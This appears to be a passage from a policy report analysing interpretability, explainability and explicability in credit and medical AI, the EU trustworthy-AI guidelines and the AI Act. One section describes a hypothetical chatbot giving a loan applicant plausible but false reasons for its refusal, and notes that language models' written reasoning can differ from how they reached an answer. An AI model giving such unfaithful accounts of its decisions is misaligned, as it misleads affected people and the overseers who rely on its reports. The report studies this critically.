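The formula is short, so if the bank publishes it, it becomes interpretable to anyone who can multiply and explainable to everyone else with a little help. But *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, a 2022 paper on computer science and law, notes that laypeople can rarely understand an algorithm's source code.

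Now suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. She can calculate that her score should have been 5 + 15 = 20, exactly enough for the loan. The loan officer agrees with her arithmetic but can't change the record. The records department refers her to the scoring team, which replies that the formula worked correctly. She understands the decision completely, but the system is not explicable, because nobody will take responsibility for the mistake.

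*AI and Ethics* (2021) describes a real project with a similar gap. People could trace where its data, model and code came from, and a legal agreement covered the parties involved, but nobody had made any particular role accountable. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review, defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. The published score could meet that definition, but an applicant who learns that her refusal came from version 4 still has nobody to contact about it. Floridi and colleagues wanted people to be able to obtain redress, and suggested an ombudsperson, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance.

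A published score can leave people dissatisfied even when a company takes responsibility for it. Schufa describes its new score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and says consumers and companies see the same score. Anyone can follow the addition. For example, a consumer with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion, according to PwC Legal. Yet the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen. One, who saw no worsening in their finances, called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

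The points show this person how the score was calculated, but not why a clean record should be worth 264 points rather than 300. A company assessing this person may also use a different score from the published one. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, Schufa said that only about a quarter of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, and that it expected about half to do so by the end of 2026.

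### A black box with a faithful explanation

The second bank tells its refused applicant by letter that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, or without her debts. A clerk has checked both claims by running the model, so the letter is faithful to the model, though it describes only part of the model's behaviour.

The letter makes the refusal explainable to the applicant, who now knows what would have changed it. The model is no more interpretable than before, since the clerk still can't follow how it reaches a score. The letter also explains very little to a regulator who wants to know how the model treats all applicants.

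*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects, much as Rudin does, that a second model built to explain the first is either unfaithful to it or not known to be faithful. This objection is weaker against the letter, because the letter makes two claims about one applicant and the clerk could test both.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless to its audience. Blackman and Veerapen quote an objection that an explanation requiring a background in computer science may help a medical system's manufacturers and auditors but give a doctor almost no information. That kind of explanation would make the system explainable to the auditors but not to the doctor.

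The second bank can satisfy both parts of the explicability principle, even with a model that nobody can read, if its letter gives the applicant a named person to reply to, with the power to check her record and reverse the refusal. If the letter names nobody, she is in the same position as the applicant with the published score.

### A chatbot that gives false reasons

Suppose another bank lets a chatbot decide who gets an overdraft. It refuses an applicant and tells her that her income is too irregular. An employee resubmits her application with a permanent contract and a steady salary, and the chatbot refuses again. When he restores the original details and changes only her postcode, it approves. He repeats each test several times, because a language model's answer can change for trivial reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of removing a comma. The results hold up,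 so the chatbot's reason was plausible but false.

The chatbot is not interpretable, because its neural network is too large for anyone to follow and its fluent answer doesn't reveal how the network works. It also doesn't make the refusal understandable, because the applicant ends up believing something untrue. The employee learns more from her tests, and a specialist might learn more still. The system is therefore explainable only to the extent that someone else can find out what it did.

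The chatbot's answer has the form of an explanation, which seems to make the chatbot explainable by the definition that Gyevnar and colleagues use. They separately require an explainable AI system to explain its outputs accurately, and the chatbot does not. Without this requirement, a bank could satisfy a demand for explainability by giving almost any reason, accurate or not.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, would call the chatbot's answer a justification, meaning a reason to accept a decision, whether or not that reason reflects how the system made it. Some justifications are sound even though the system did not use them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition but had added the numbers another way. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same point about the reasoning that language models write out, which can be a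 valid way to reach the answer without being how the model reached it.

This doesn't harm someone who only needs the sum. But the overdraft applicant might spend a year looking for a permanent job, only for the chatbot to refuse her again.

In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, most features linked to misleading explanations were not protected characteristics such as race or sex. When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people in a pair differed in education, and about 1.25 times as common if they differed in occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. An auditor who looked only for hidden biases, such as the one the postcode suggests, would miss many false reasons.

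The chatbot is not explicable either, even if the bank puts a manager in charge of appeals. The applicant will send the manager her payslips because she thinks her income was the problem. She might have been better off with no explanation, because she would then have had to ask for one.

### An opaque medical tool with safeguards

A hospital uses a neural network to flag moles that need a biopsy, but nobody can say why the network cleared a particular mole. The hospital has validated the network on its own patients, and it logs every photograph, output and model version. Outside auditors compare error rates between groups of patients, and any patient can ask a dermatologist to look again.

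The network is not interpretable. It is explainable in some respects, because the hospital can tell patients what the tool is for, how often it errs and where it performs badly, but its individual outputs remain unexplained.

Explicability is harder to judge. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives users good reason to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. The hospital's validation helps with trustworthiness, and its logs and audits help with accountability. People could learn from the logs, for instance, that a nurse photographed the wrong mole or that the hospital was running an outdated version, but not why the current version misread a good photograph. Floridi and colleagues consider that kind of understanding necessary for accountability.

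The appeal fills part of this gap, because the dermatologist can give reasons for her own decision. But she has to examine the mole herself without knowing what the network responded to. If the network is usually more accurate than she is, she can't tell whether it detected something she missed or made a mistake.

The tool is therefore partly explicable. People can understand its purpose and limits but not its individual outputs, and someone is accountable for its use. The EU ethics guidelines accept similar measures as a fallback for black boxes. Ethicists disagree about whether this is enough. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of publications on decision-support systems, found 15 that called for openness about risks and benefits and 14 that required post hoc explanations. This hospital could provide only the openness. In another six, the required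 level of explainability depended on how effective and explainable current best practice is. The tool might meet that standard if dermatologists can't fully explain their own judgments either.

### What each notion demands

Two limited implications survive these cases. An interpretable model is explainable to anyone who can read it, though other people may need help. An explicable system must be explainable in some respect, because the principle requires understanding as well as responsibility. Otherwise, a system can have one property without another, partly because each notion makes demands on different parties:

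| Demand on | Interpretability | Explainability | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | A model in a form that people can follow | Enough access to its workings or outputs for someone to produce and check an account | The same access, plus records that let someone investigate and correct a decision |
| The explainer | Nothing, if the reader can follow the model alone | A faithful account that answers the audience's question | The same, plus directions to whoever can change the decision |
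| The audience | The skill and time to read the model | Enough background to follow the account | The same, plus knowledge of how to object |
| The institution | Letting the reader see the model | Providing an explainer and checking the explanations | Openness, a person who answers for the system, and a way to appeal and obtain redress |

A bank could therefore improve its model without becoming any more explicable, if what it lacks is a working complaints department.

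### Which word is the wider one

Published orderings of the terms often contradict one another. One can test whether a contradiction is merely verbal by asking what each author would say about a particular system. The disagreement is only about words if they agree on what the second bank's applicant can find out and do but call it by different names.

Rosenfeld and Richardson treat explainability as the most general term. For them, the goal of explainability is for a user to understand a system's logic, and interpretable elements are a means to that. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues also call explainability more general than interpretability, which it covers or enables. They describe interpretability as passive, because a person can assign meaning to the system, and explainability as active, because the system produces details or reasons that a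 person can make sense of.

*Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* reverses the order, making interpretability the goal and explanations the tools for reaching it. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly say that explainability provides insights and that interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense to the audience. All four works agree that people give explanations so that others will understand, and they differ mostly over what to call that understanding. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare* defends its choice partly by saying that computer scientists use "interpretability" more often.

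The review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports that Linardatos and colleagues connect explainability with a model's internal logic and interpretability with the intuition behind its outputs. This is roughly the reverse of how this report uses the two terms. A reader could swap them back without changing any claim about how a system works.

*Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (2023) states that explainable models are interpretable by default, while the reverse is not always true. If an interpretable model is one that people can read, the second bank's model is a counterexample. If it is one that people can understand with the help of an explanation, the claim is true almost by definition. Even if everyone adopted the same definitions, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and the defenders of post hoc explanation would still disagree about how much a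 stand-in can reveal about a black box.

### Opposites or synonyms

Some authors treat interpretability and explainability as opposites. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* describes this technical usage, in which interpretable models are transparent as built, while explainable ones need a second model to show how they work. By that definition, the first bank's formula is not explainable, although everyone agrees that any loan officer could explain it. This disagreement is therefore also about what the words mean.

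The contrast also fits mixed systems badly. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a system that rates the credibility of web domains. The system may not be fully interpretable at the parameter level, but its intermediate modules give justifications for their classifications, and its last step is a readable decision tree. The researchers did not evaluate the quality of the justifications. Zhong avoids choosing one label by treating interpreting and explaining as things people do. An analyst interprets a model and explains it to someone else, who then has to interpret the explanation.

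Even if Rudin and the defenders of black-box models agreed on what the terms mean, they would still disagree about which kind of model a bank should use.

Other authors treat the two words as synonyms. Gyevnar et al. and Čyras et al. both cite Miller as an example. Beaudouin, Bloch et al. (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, defend this usage by citing a dictionary that defines interpreting something as explaining its meaning. They think the differences between authors' definitions matter only as evidence that there is no consensus.

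Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 said the terms were interchangeable, but 10 said that interpretability meant understanding the model itself, so at least two said both.

Using the words as synonyms does little harm if people distinguish readable models from black boxes in some other way. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish explanations of a whole algorithm from explanations of one decision, but that doesn't separate the two kinds of model. A stand-in for the second bank's model would explain the whole algorithm even though nobody could read the original. If a hospital orders an "explainable" system, either a readable formula or a black box that generates explanations could satisfy the contract.

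### Explicability at the bottom or the top

Bruckert and colleagues rank explicability, in their weaker sense, just below explainability. For interpretability, Schwalbe and Finzel also require that people be able to understand the model's purpose. The second bank could make its model explicable in Bruckert and colleagues' sense by opening its files to a specialist, but that would not satisfy Floridi and colleagues. The two groups disagree only about what the word means, since both could accept that the specialist can inspect the model and that the applicant still has nobody to complain to.

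The ladder also includes the factual claim that explicability forms the basis for explainability. Yet the second bank's clerk could explain a refusal without looking inside the model. Bruckert and colleagues themselves describe LIME, a method that explains a black box's output by fitting a simple model to its outputs for similar inputs. Their claim holds only if being able to inspect a system's outputs is enough to make it explicable. They seem to allow this when they say that results as well as models must be explicable.

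*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* calls explicability an umbrella term. An umbrella term can be wide because it makes many demands, and fewer systems will then meet all of them. Explainability is wider than interpretability in a different sense, because more systems qualify as explainable, including some black boxes. One can therefore say consistently that explainability is wider than interpretability and that explicability covers both.

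Researchers disagree more substantially about what explicability includes. Ursin and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, distinguish four levels: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Responsibility is not among them, so the published loan score could satisfy all four with nobody to correct its mistakes. It would not be explicable by Floridi and colleagues' definition, which includes responsibility.

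Beaudouin and colleagues instead treat accountability as a separate goal, to which explainability, traceability and auditability all contribute. The hospital has traceability and auditability but can't explain the network's individual outputs. People who agreed on every definition could still disagree about whether the hospital's logs, audits and appeals were enough for accountability, because they might disagree about what the hospital owes a patient whose melanoma the network missed.

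## How the EU ethics guidelines use the three terms

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, the final guidelines in April 2019 and a revised checklist in July 2020. All three documents are voluntary, and all three use the word "explainability", though not always for the same thing. The group came to accept logs and audits as a partial substitute when nobody can explain an output.

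### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) takes its five principles from AI4People. Floridi and three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, were members of the group. The draft gives each principle a motto, such as "Do Good" for beneficence and "Be Fair" for justice. The motto for explicability is "Operate transparently".

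In the paragraph under the motto, the group also asked for systems to be intelligible to people "at varying levels of comprehension and expertise". A bank that published code no applicant could read would be operating transparently but would not meet this requirement. Auditors should be able to examine both the algorithm and the supply of data behind it. The group called all this technological transparency and added "business model transparency", which means telling people what the developers and deployers of a system intend. For instance, an applicant might want to know that the bank also uses her credit score to decide which insurance to sell her.

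In a footnote explaining its choice of word, the group acknowledged that the literature normally uses "explainability". It credited Floridi and colleagues with introducing "explicability" to cover both intelligibility and explainability, and so to capture the need for transparency and accountability. But the two parts AI4People proposed were intelligibility and accountability. The group replaced accountability with explainability and treated accountability as a result of it. Explainability does not guarantee accountability, however, since the applicant whose bank confused her with a namesake had a complete explanation and still nobody would correct her record.

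The main text is closer to AI4People, since it says directly that explicability requires accountability measures. The only example it gives is that people may request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision. They may ask the organisation, the developer, whoever put the system into use "or another party in the supply chain", so an applicant could spend months being sent from one to the next.

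Eight pages after the footnote, the draft redefines explainability as "a form of transparency", consisting of the ability to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system makes decisions and learns. This definition does not include an audience, which brings it closer to interpretability, a word that does not appear in the draft.

The group set its most demanding standard in a passage on auditing. It wrote that when a system significantly affects people's lives, laypeople should be able to understand the causality of its decision-making and how organisations put it into practice. The group also wrote that a system is trustworthy only if people can understand why it behaved as it did, and admitted that this was still an open problem for neural networks. On a strict reading of these sentences, neither the second bank's model nor any language model since would count as trustworthy.

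In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, Loi (2019) responded to the draft on behalf of the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch and a Swiss research task force. He saw a similar danger but blamed the demands for traceability and auditability, warning that most current AI development could turn out to be a dead end if every system had to meet them. Traceability seems the wrong thing to blame, because the second bank can easily record which data it used, which version of the model was running and what the output was. According to the draft, such records can show how a decision came about but not always why. A black box can't provide the reason for a decision, and the group later relaxed its demand for one.

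### The explicability paragraph of April 2019

The European Commission published the final text in April 2019 as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, although the expert group wrote it and remained responsible for its contents. After receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, the group cut the five principles to four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability.

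The final guidelines dropped beneficence as a principle. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, counts its inclusion among the most controversial points in the process, and says that the sides members took often didn't match the interests they represented. The guidelines kept explicability, which critics such as Cortese and colleagues would fold into the four principles of medical ethics, one of which is beneficence. Under the guidelines, a hospital that wants to defend an accurate black box can no longer cite a duty to do good, and has to argue that a less accurate system would do harm.

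The guidelines' paragraph on explicability begins with the claim that explicability is crucial for building and maintaining trust. According to Cheon, supporters of the principle have not settled its purpose, since some say it serves trust and others autonomy. Loi had already objected to the emphasis on trust in the draft guidelines. He argued that trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking, so people who trust a system are unlikely to be inquisitive about it. This is probably true of most bank customers, but Loi also thinks their trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can check the system, and that minority needs information.

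The group also asks for transparent processes and openness about what a system is for and what it can do. The second bank could meet both requests with an adequate page on its website.

The guidelines set a harder requirement for individual decisions, which should be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. A refusal affects the applicant directly and, indirectly, her partner, who had hoped to move into the house. A parole decision indirectly affects everyone who lives near the released prisoner, but the group does not say how much of the prisoner's file these neighbours should see.

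The guidelines justify explaining decisions on the grounds that people can't properly contest a decision without such information. This is a better reason than trust, because an explanation can be valuable when it makes someone distrust the result. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment has grounds for an appeal and much less confidence in the bank.

The exception follows at once. The group observes that nobody can always explain why a model produced a particular output, or what combination of inputs contributed to it. It calls such models black boxes and suggests other "explicability measures" for them:

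- Traceability means documenting the data, the processes and the decisions.
- Auditability means enabling people to assess the algorithms, data and design.
- Communication means being open about the system's capabilities.

The group says that these measures "may be required", provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

Finally, the need for explicability depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the group's example, a poor shopping recommendation raises little ethical concern, but a mistake about whether to release a prisoner on parole raises a great deal. Robbins had named the draft guidelines among the documents containing the principle he criticised. Making the need for an explanation depend on the decision partly answers his criticism.

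A model may refuse a loan applicant because of her birthplace and still be right that she would have defaulted. Measuring the stakes by the harm of a wrong output leaves out cases like hers. The principle of fairness presumably covers her, but without an explanation she may never find out that she has grounds to complain.

### Explainability as part of transparency

The guidelines turn the four principles into seven requirements for practitioners. Explicability corresponds mainly to the fourth requirement, transparency, which has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Auditability and redress come under the seventh requirement, accountability.

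This arrangement corrects the draft's footnote, which treated accountability as a by-product of explanation. But it also separates transparency from accountability, which AI4People had wanted to keep together. A bank could assign transparency to its data scientists and accountability to its lawyers, and both teams could finish their work without noticing that the refusal letter names nobody who can change a decision.

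Explainability now covers both technical processes and the related human decisions, such as the bank's choice to use the system for loans. The group wants organisations to be able to explain how far a system shapes their decisions, why they designed it as they did and why they use it. Organisations can give many of these explanations even for a black box. The second bank's managers, for example, know why they bought the model.

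According to the guidelines, when an AI system has a significant impact on people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it makes decisions. The explanation should be timely and suit the expertise of the person who receives it, for example a "layperson, regulator or researcher". The draft guidelines had called for laypersons to understand the causality of the process, a standard that is harder to meet than a "suitable" explanation but easier to enforce.

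The three examples also omit the loan officer. An explanation written for a customer would tell her little she didn't already know. Before deciding whether to overrule the model, she needs to know, for example, whether its output already reflects the applicant's new job. The guidelines don't exclude her, since the list only gives examples, but a team that treated it as complete would write no explanation for the person who has to use the output.

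The group also warns that organisations may have to trade explainability against accuracy. Rudin denies that this trade-off is general, at least for structured data such as loan records. The group hedges its claim but applies it to the wrong property. Where the trade-off exists, it concerns interpretability, because a bank may lose accuracy when it replaces a black box with a readable model. If the second bank's clerk instead tests what would have changed a refusal and writes to the applicant, the system becomes more explainable to her and its predictions stay as accurate as before. By attaching the trade-off to explainability, the group gives organisations an excuse to withhold explanations that would not reduce accuracy.

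### The assessment list and its revision

The third chapter of the guidelines lists questions for teams that build, buy or use AI systems. The draft's list was shorter, and its transparency questions covered only purpose and traceability. But one item was about the decisions a system would make in different cases, such as for other subgroups, so it was in effect a question about counterfactuals.

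The 2019 list has separate questions on explainability, and the word "interpretability" first appears there. Teams should ask whether they designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and whether they tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. They should also ask whether they can examine interpretability after training or have access to the model's internal workflow. Here the word means roughly what Rudin means by it, a property of the model that developers can choose. The second bank, with its three inputs, would have had trouble truthfully saying that it had tried to use the simplest model.

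Another question is whether the team has ensured an explanation of the system's choices that all users can understand. This is stricter than the main text, which calls only for explanations that suit their recipients. It is also stricter than the fallback, because a team with a black-box system would have to answer no even if it met every condition in the explicability paragraph.

Haste may partly explain these inconsistencies. Smuha reports that the group had nine months to write the guidelines while also preparing a second report. It had planned to try the list on a few use cases before releasing it, but ran out of time, and remained sceptical about publishing the chapter containing it by the deadline. A pilot ran from June to December 2019 instead, with two public questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies.

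The result, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), puts much of the 2019 paragraph on explicability, including the fallback measures, under the heading of explainability. That section now has only two questions: whether the team explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys them about whether they understand those decisions. It no longer includes the question about the simplest and most interpretable model.

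The glossary still uses "interpretability", but in a looser sense, to refer to comprehensibility, explainability or understandability. This nearly makes it a synonym of explainability. Part of a system is interpretable if at least an outside observer can understand it and find its meaning. The definition of explainability is stricter because it requires a system to be intelligible to non-experts. A report that only auditors could follow might therefore make a system interpretable without making it explainable.

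Asking people whether they understand is better than assuming that they do, but such a survey can easily measure plausibility instead of understanding. The overdraft applicant would report that she understood the decision after the chatbot told her that her income was too irregular. A team would learn more by checking whether users can predict the system's outputs, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested.

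The two questions also concern users, whom the revised list elsewhere distinguishes from "subjects", the people affected by a system's decisions. In a bank, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without telling the applicant anything. The group probably did not intend this, since the introduction to the questions mentions the people affected, but a busy team is more likely to work from the questions than from the introduction.

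The revised list serves domain users well in two ways. It recommends that front-end staff who will work with a system take part in the assessment, along with developers, lawyers and managers. A loan officer who took part could point out that she doesn't know what a score of 0.794 means. The list also includes a question about whether the organisation has procedures to stop users from relying on the system too much. A fluent but false explanation might encourage them to do so.

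Organisations assess themselves, however, and may leave out elements they consider irrelevant to their system or sector. The group does not guarantee that a system that passes the assessment meets the seven requirements.

### Who has to provide the explanation

According to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, explanations should suit the people who receive them, but the summary does not specify who should provide them. Smuha notes that the guidelines address "AI practitioners", which the expert group defines as everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, except as end-users or consumers. Developers should apply the requirements when they design a system, and deployers should make sure the systems they use meet them.

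This gives the second bank and its supplier a general share of responsibility, but doesn't settle which of them must answer the applicant's letter. The supplier can test the model but knows nothing about the applicant, while the bank has her file but may have access only to the model's outputs. Explaining her refusal requires both the tests and the file, so the companies would have to agree in advance on who tests the case, who checks the file and who signs the letter. The guidelines would be more useful if they told deployers to make that agreement before buying a system.

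The loan officer's position is also unclear. She uses the system professionally, which suggests that she is a practitioner with duties of her own, which may include giving the applicant an explanation. But she may also count as an end-user, whom the definition leaves out, and in that role she may be owed an explanation herself. In practice she both owes an explanation and is owed one, since she can hardly give the applicant an explanation that she hasn't received.

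### Whether the fallback empties the principle

Under the fallback, the group accepts systems that can't explain their decisions, although it says that people can't properly contest a decision without an explanation. An organisation that wants to avoid explaining itself could buy a black-box system and offer records and audits instead.

How much these measures help depends on what went wrong. Suppose an audit of the second bank finds that 4 in every 100 refusals are based on a false entry in the applicant's file. If the bank keeps good records, a refused applicant can ask which three figures it used for her and see at once whether her refusal was based on a false entry. She can then contest it without knowing anything about the model. But if the audit finds that the model is too harsh on certain combinations of debts and missed payments, she couldn't tell from her records whether this decided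 her case. The bank would have to correct the model and score everyone again, and she would have to rely on the auditors to insist on it.

The fallback therefore preserves much of explicability but omits the reason for the individual output, which is what most applicants ask for.

A more serious weakness is that the guidelines do not define when an explanation is impossible. If an explanation only has to identify which inputs mattered, one is almost always possible. The clerk's two tests produced one for a black box, and a program that calculates Shapley values will produce one for nearly any model with a manageable number of inputs. If an explanation has to match everything the model did, as Rudin would insist, it is impossible for most neural networks, so the exception would apply to most of them. An organisation can choose the lenient standard when it advertises its system as explainable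 and the strict one when an applicant demands reasons.

The paragraph also does not require anyone to show that a black box was necessary. The 2019 list included a question about the simplest model, which came close to such a requirement, but the 2020 revision dropped it. Cheon's prima facie duty is stricter on this point.

The guidelines contain two limits that an organisation could not honestly ignore. The first is that the need for explanation depends on the stakes. A film recommender with good records and no explanations seems acceptable, but it would be hard to read the contrast with parole as permission to treat prisoners the same way. The second is in the section on trade-offs, which the group added after commenters asked what to do when principles conflict. Smuha quotes its conclusion that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of the system "should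 not proceed in that form". This rule might well apply to a parole board that could give a prisoner no reasons, but the board would apply it to itself, and the group did not say which systems fail the test.

The group's 52 members adopted the guidelines by consensus. According to Smuha, all of them signed, although any member could have written a dissenting opinion. A text that needs approval from so many people tends to include phrases like "to the extent possible", which each member could presumably interpret in an acceptable way.

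### Criticism from outside and the coordinator's reply

Commenters disagreed about the draft's tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained that it was negative towards AI overall, while Smuha recalls that others found it too optimistic. Loi pointed to the group's membership, which he counted as 24 business representatives, 17 academics, 5 people from civil society and 6 others. Smuha answers this kind of criticism by citing the rule of consensus, which prevented any one camp from imposing its views. But that rule also allowed any camp to hold out against a stricter text, so it was a weaker safeguard against the text being watered down than against one camp dominating.

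Loi's more lasting criticism is that accountability is pointless if society lacks people with the information, skills, motivation and time to assess AI systems. The fallback measures of traceability and auditability give an applicant a file and an auditor the right conditions for an audit, but neither ensures that anyone is able to do the audit. The draft had partly recognised this problem when it said that regulators would need to develop new tools and undergo a "digital transformation". Loi adds that experts alone won't suffice, because some unfair results show up only once a system is in use, and the people it affects may be the first to notice. They are more likely to notice if someone has told them why they were refused.

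He also saw conflicts that the draft omitted. Complete records of decisions may contain private data about the people concerned, and organisations often regard their models as trade secrets. The new section on trade-offs covers such tensions in general terms, but someone still has to weigh the applicant's interest in a full record against the privacy of the other people in it.

Other critics accused the group of "ethics-washing", or offering voluntary principles to avoid binding law. Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that expert groups have no power to make law, and that many EU regulations already applied to AI. The final text states that it is not meant to replace present or future regulation. This is a fair defence of the group, though Smuha coordinated the project. But an applicant whose bank declines to follow the guidelines still can't enforce them.

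Smuha's stronger evidence is that in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published policy recommendations that called on the EU to consider binding rules for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. She mentions traceability, auditability and oversight before deployment as possible obligations. The April guidelines had included the first two as fallback measures for cases in which nobody could explain a system's output.

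## How laws, standards and other principles use the terms

The EU adopted its binding rules, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act keeps much of the expert group's vocabulary but does not include "explicability" as a principle. *Recital 27*, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the Act, refers to "seven non-binding ethical principles" from the 2019 guidelines. These are actually the group's seven practical requirements. The recital does not mention the four principles behind them, which included explicability.

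Under transparency, the recital calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", without defining how much of each is appropriate. It includes both, whereas in the guidelines traceability could partly replace an explanation that nobody was able to give. A recital creates no duties, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and under *Recital 7* the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

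### What the AI Act requires, and from whom

The Act's explanation duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they belong to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which EU safety law already regulates. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and then put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. The second bank is a deployer, and its supplier is the provider.

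*Article 13* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". To interpret an output in this sense, the bank has to understand what it means, but doesn't have to be able to follow how the model produced it. Suppose the supplier explains in its instructions that 20 in every 100 past borrowers with a risk value near 0.794 defaulted, compared with 3 in 100 borrowers overall. The bank can then interpret the value, although nobody can follow how the model calculated it.

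The instructions must also cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The item closest to individual outputs is the system's technical capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output", which must be included only "where applicable". A supplier whose model has no explanation tool can presumably leave this item out, so Article 13 requires suppliers to describe such tools but not to build them.

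The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers, which are mostly organisations. A bank with one data scientist who understands them might meet this standard even if none of its loan officers do. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the individuals who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, "correctly interpret" its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

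These two articles describe the loan officer's position better than the 2019 guidelines did. She must know what 0.794 means and be allowed to overrule it, but neither article requires her to be able to tell the applicant why the model produced that number.

*Article 86* gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank must give her this explanation itself rather than send her to the supplier.

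The bank might reply that its model gave her 4 points, that applicants need 20, and that the loan officer looked at her file and saw no reason to depart from the score. That explains the model's role. It is less certain that the "main elements" include her debts and missed payment, because these are elements of the model's output and Article 86 refers to the decision. But a letter that left them out would be of little use to her, and it is hard to see how it could count as a meaningful explanation.

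*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a 2026 paper that uses credit scoring as its example, finds that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and argues that lawyers should interpret the word "explanation" broadly. It applies the idea of "justifiable AI", which means presenting the legal rationale or supporting evidence for a result. Müller's rejected credit card applicant wanted something similar. Shapley values can show that a missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, but not why the bank is entitled to hold it against her.

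The bank also needs information to base its explanation on, and its supplier knows the system better than it does. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard document for communicating explanations of a system's individual outputs. Such cards could help providers meet their duties under Article 13, and deployers could draw on them when an affected person asks for an explanation. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which Austria's social ministry commissioned from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, advises businesses on how to respond to these requests.

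Article 86 excludes high-risk systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III) and every system that is high-risk only because it belongs to a regulated product. The hospital's network for checking moles would normally count as a medical device. A patient whose melanoma it missed would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, while someone refused a loan would.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

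Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed part of the Act, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

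Many older systems will be exempt even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by then only if the design later changes significantly. The Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If the second bank's supplier starts selling its model in November 2027, the supplier could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 13. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

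The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone it, so under the Act's general rule it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, to December 2027.

An applicant could reply that Annex III is only a list, which already exists, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay her right. The bank's better argument rests on Article 111(2). Read literally, it exempts operators of existing high-risk systems from everything in the Act except its prohibitions until they change the design. Article 86 would then apply to almost no systems for now. A court may have to decide whether the legislators meant this, and until then an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

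Article 4's duty on staff AI literacy already applies, but the same amendment weakened it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank can therefore offer its loan officers a course on the scoring system without checking whether they understood it.

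### The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved"

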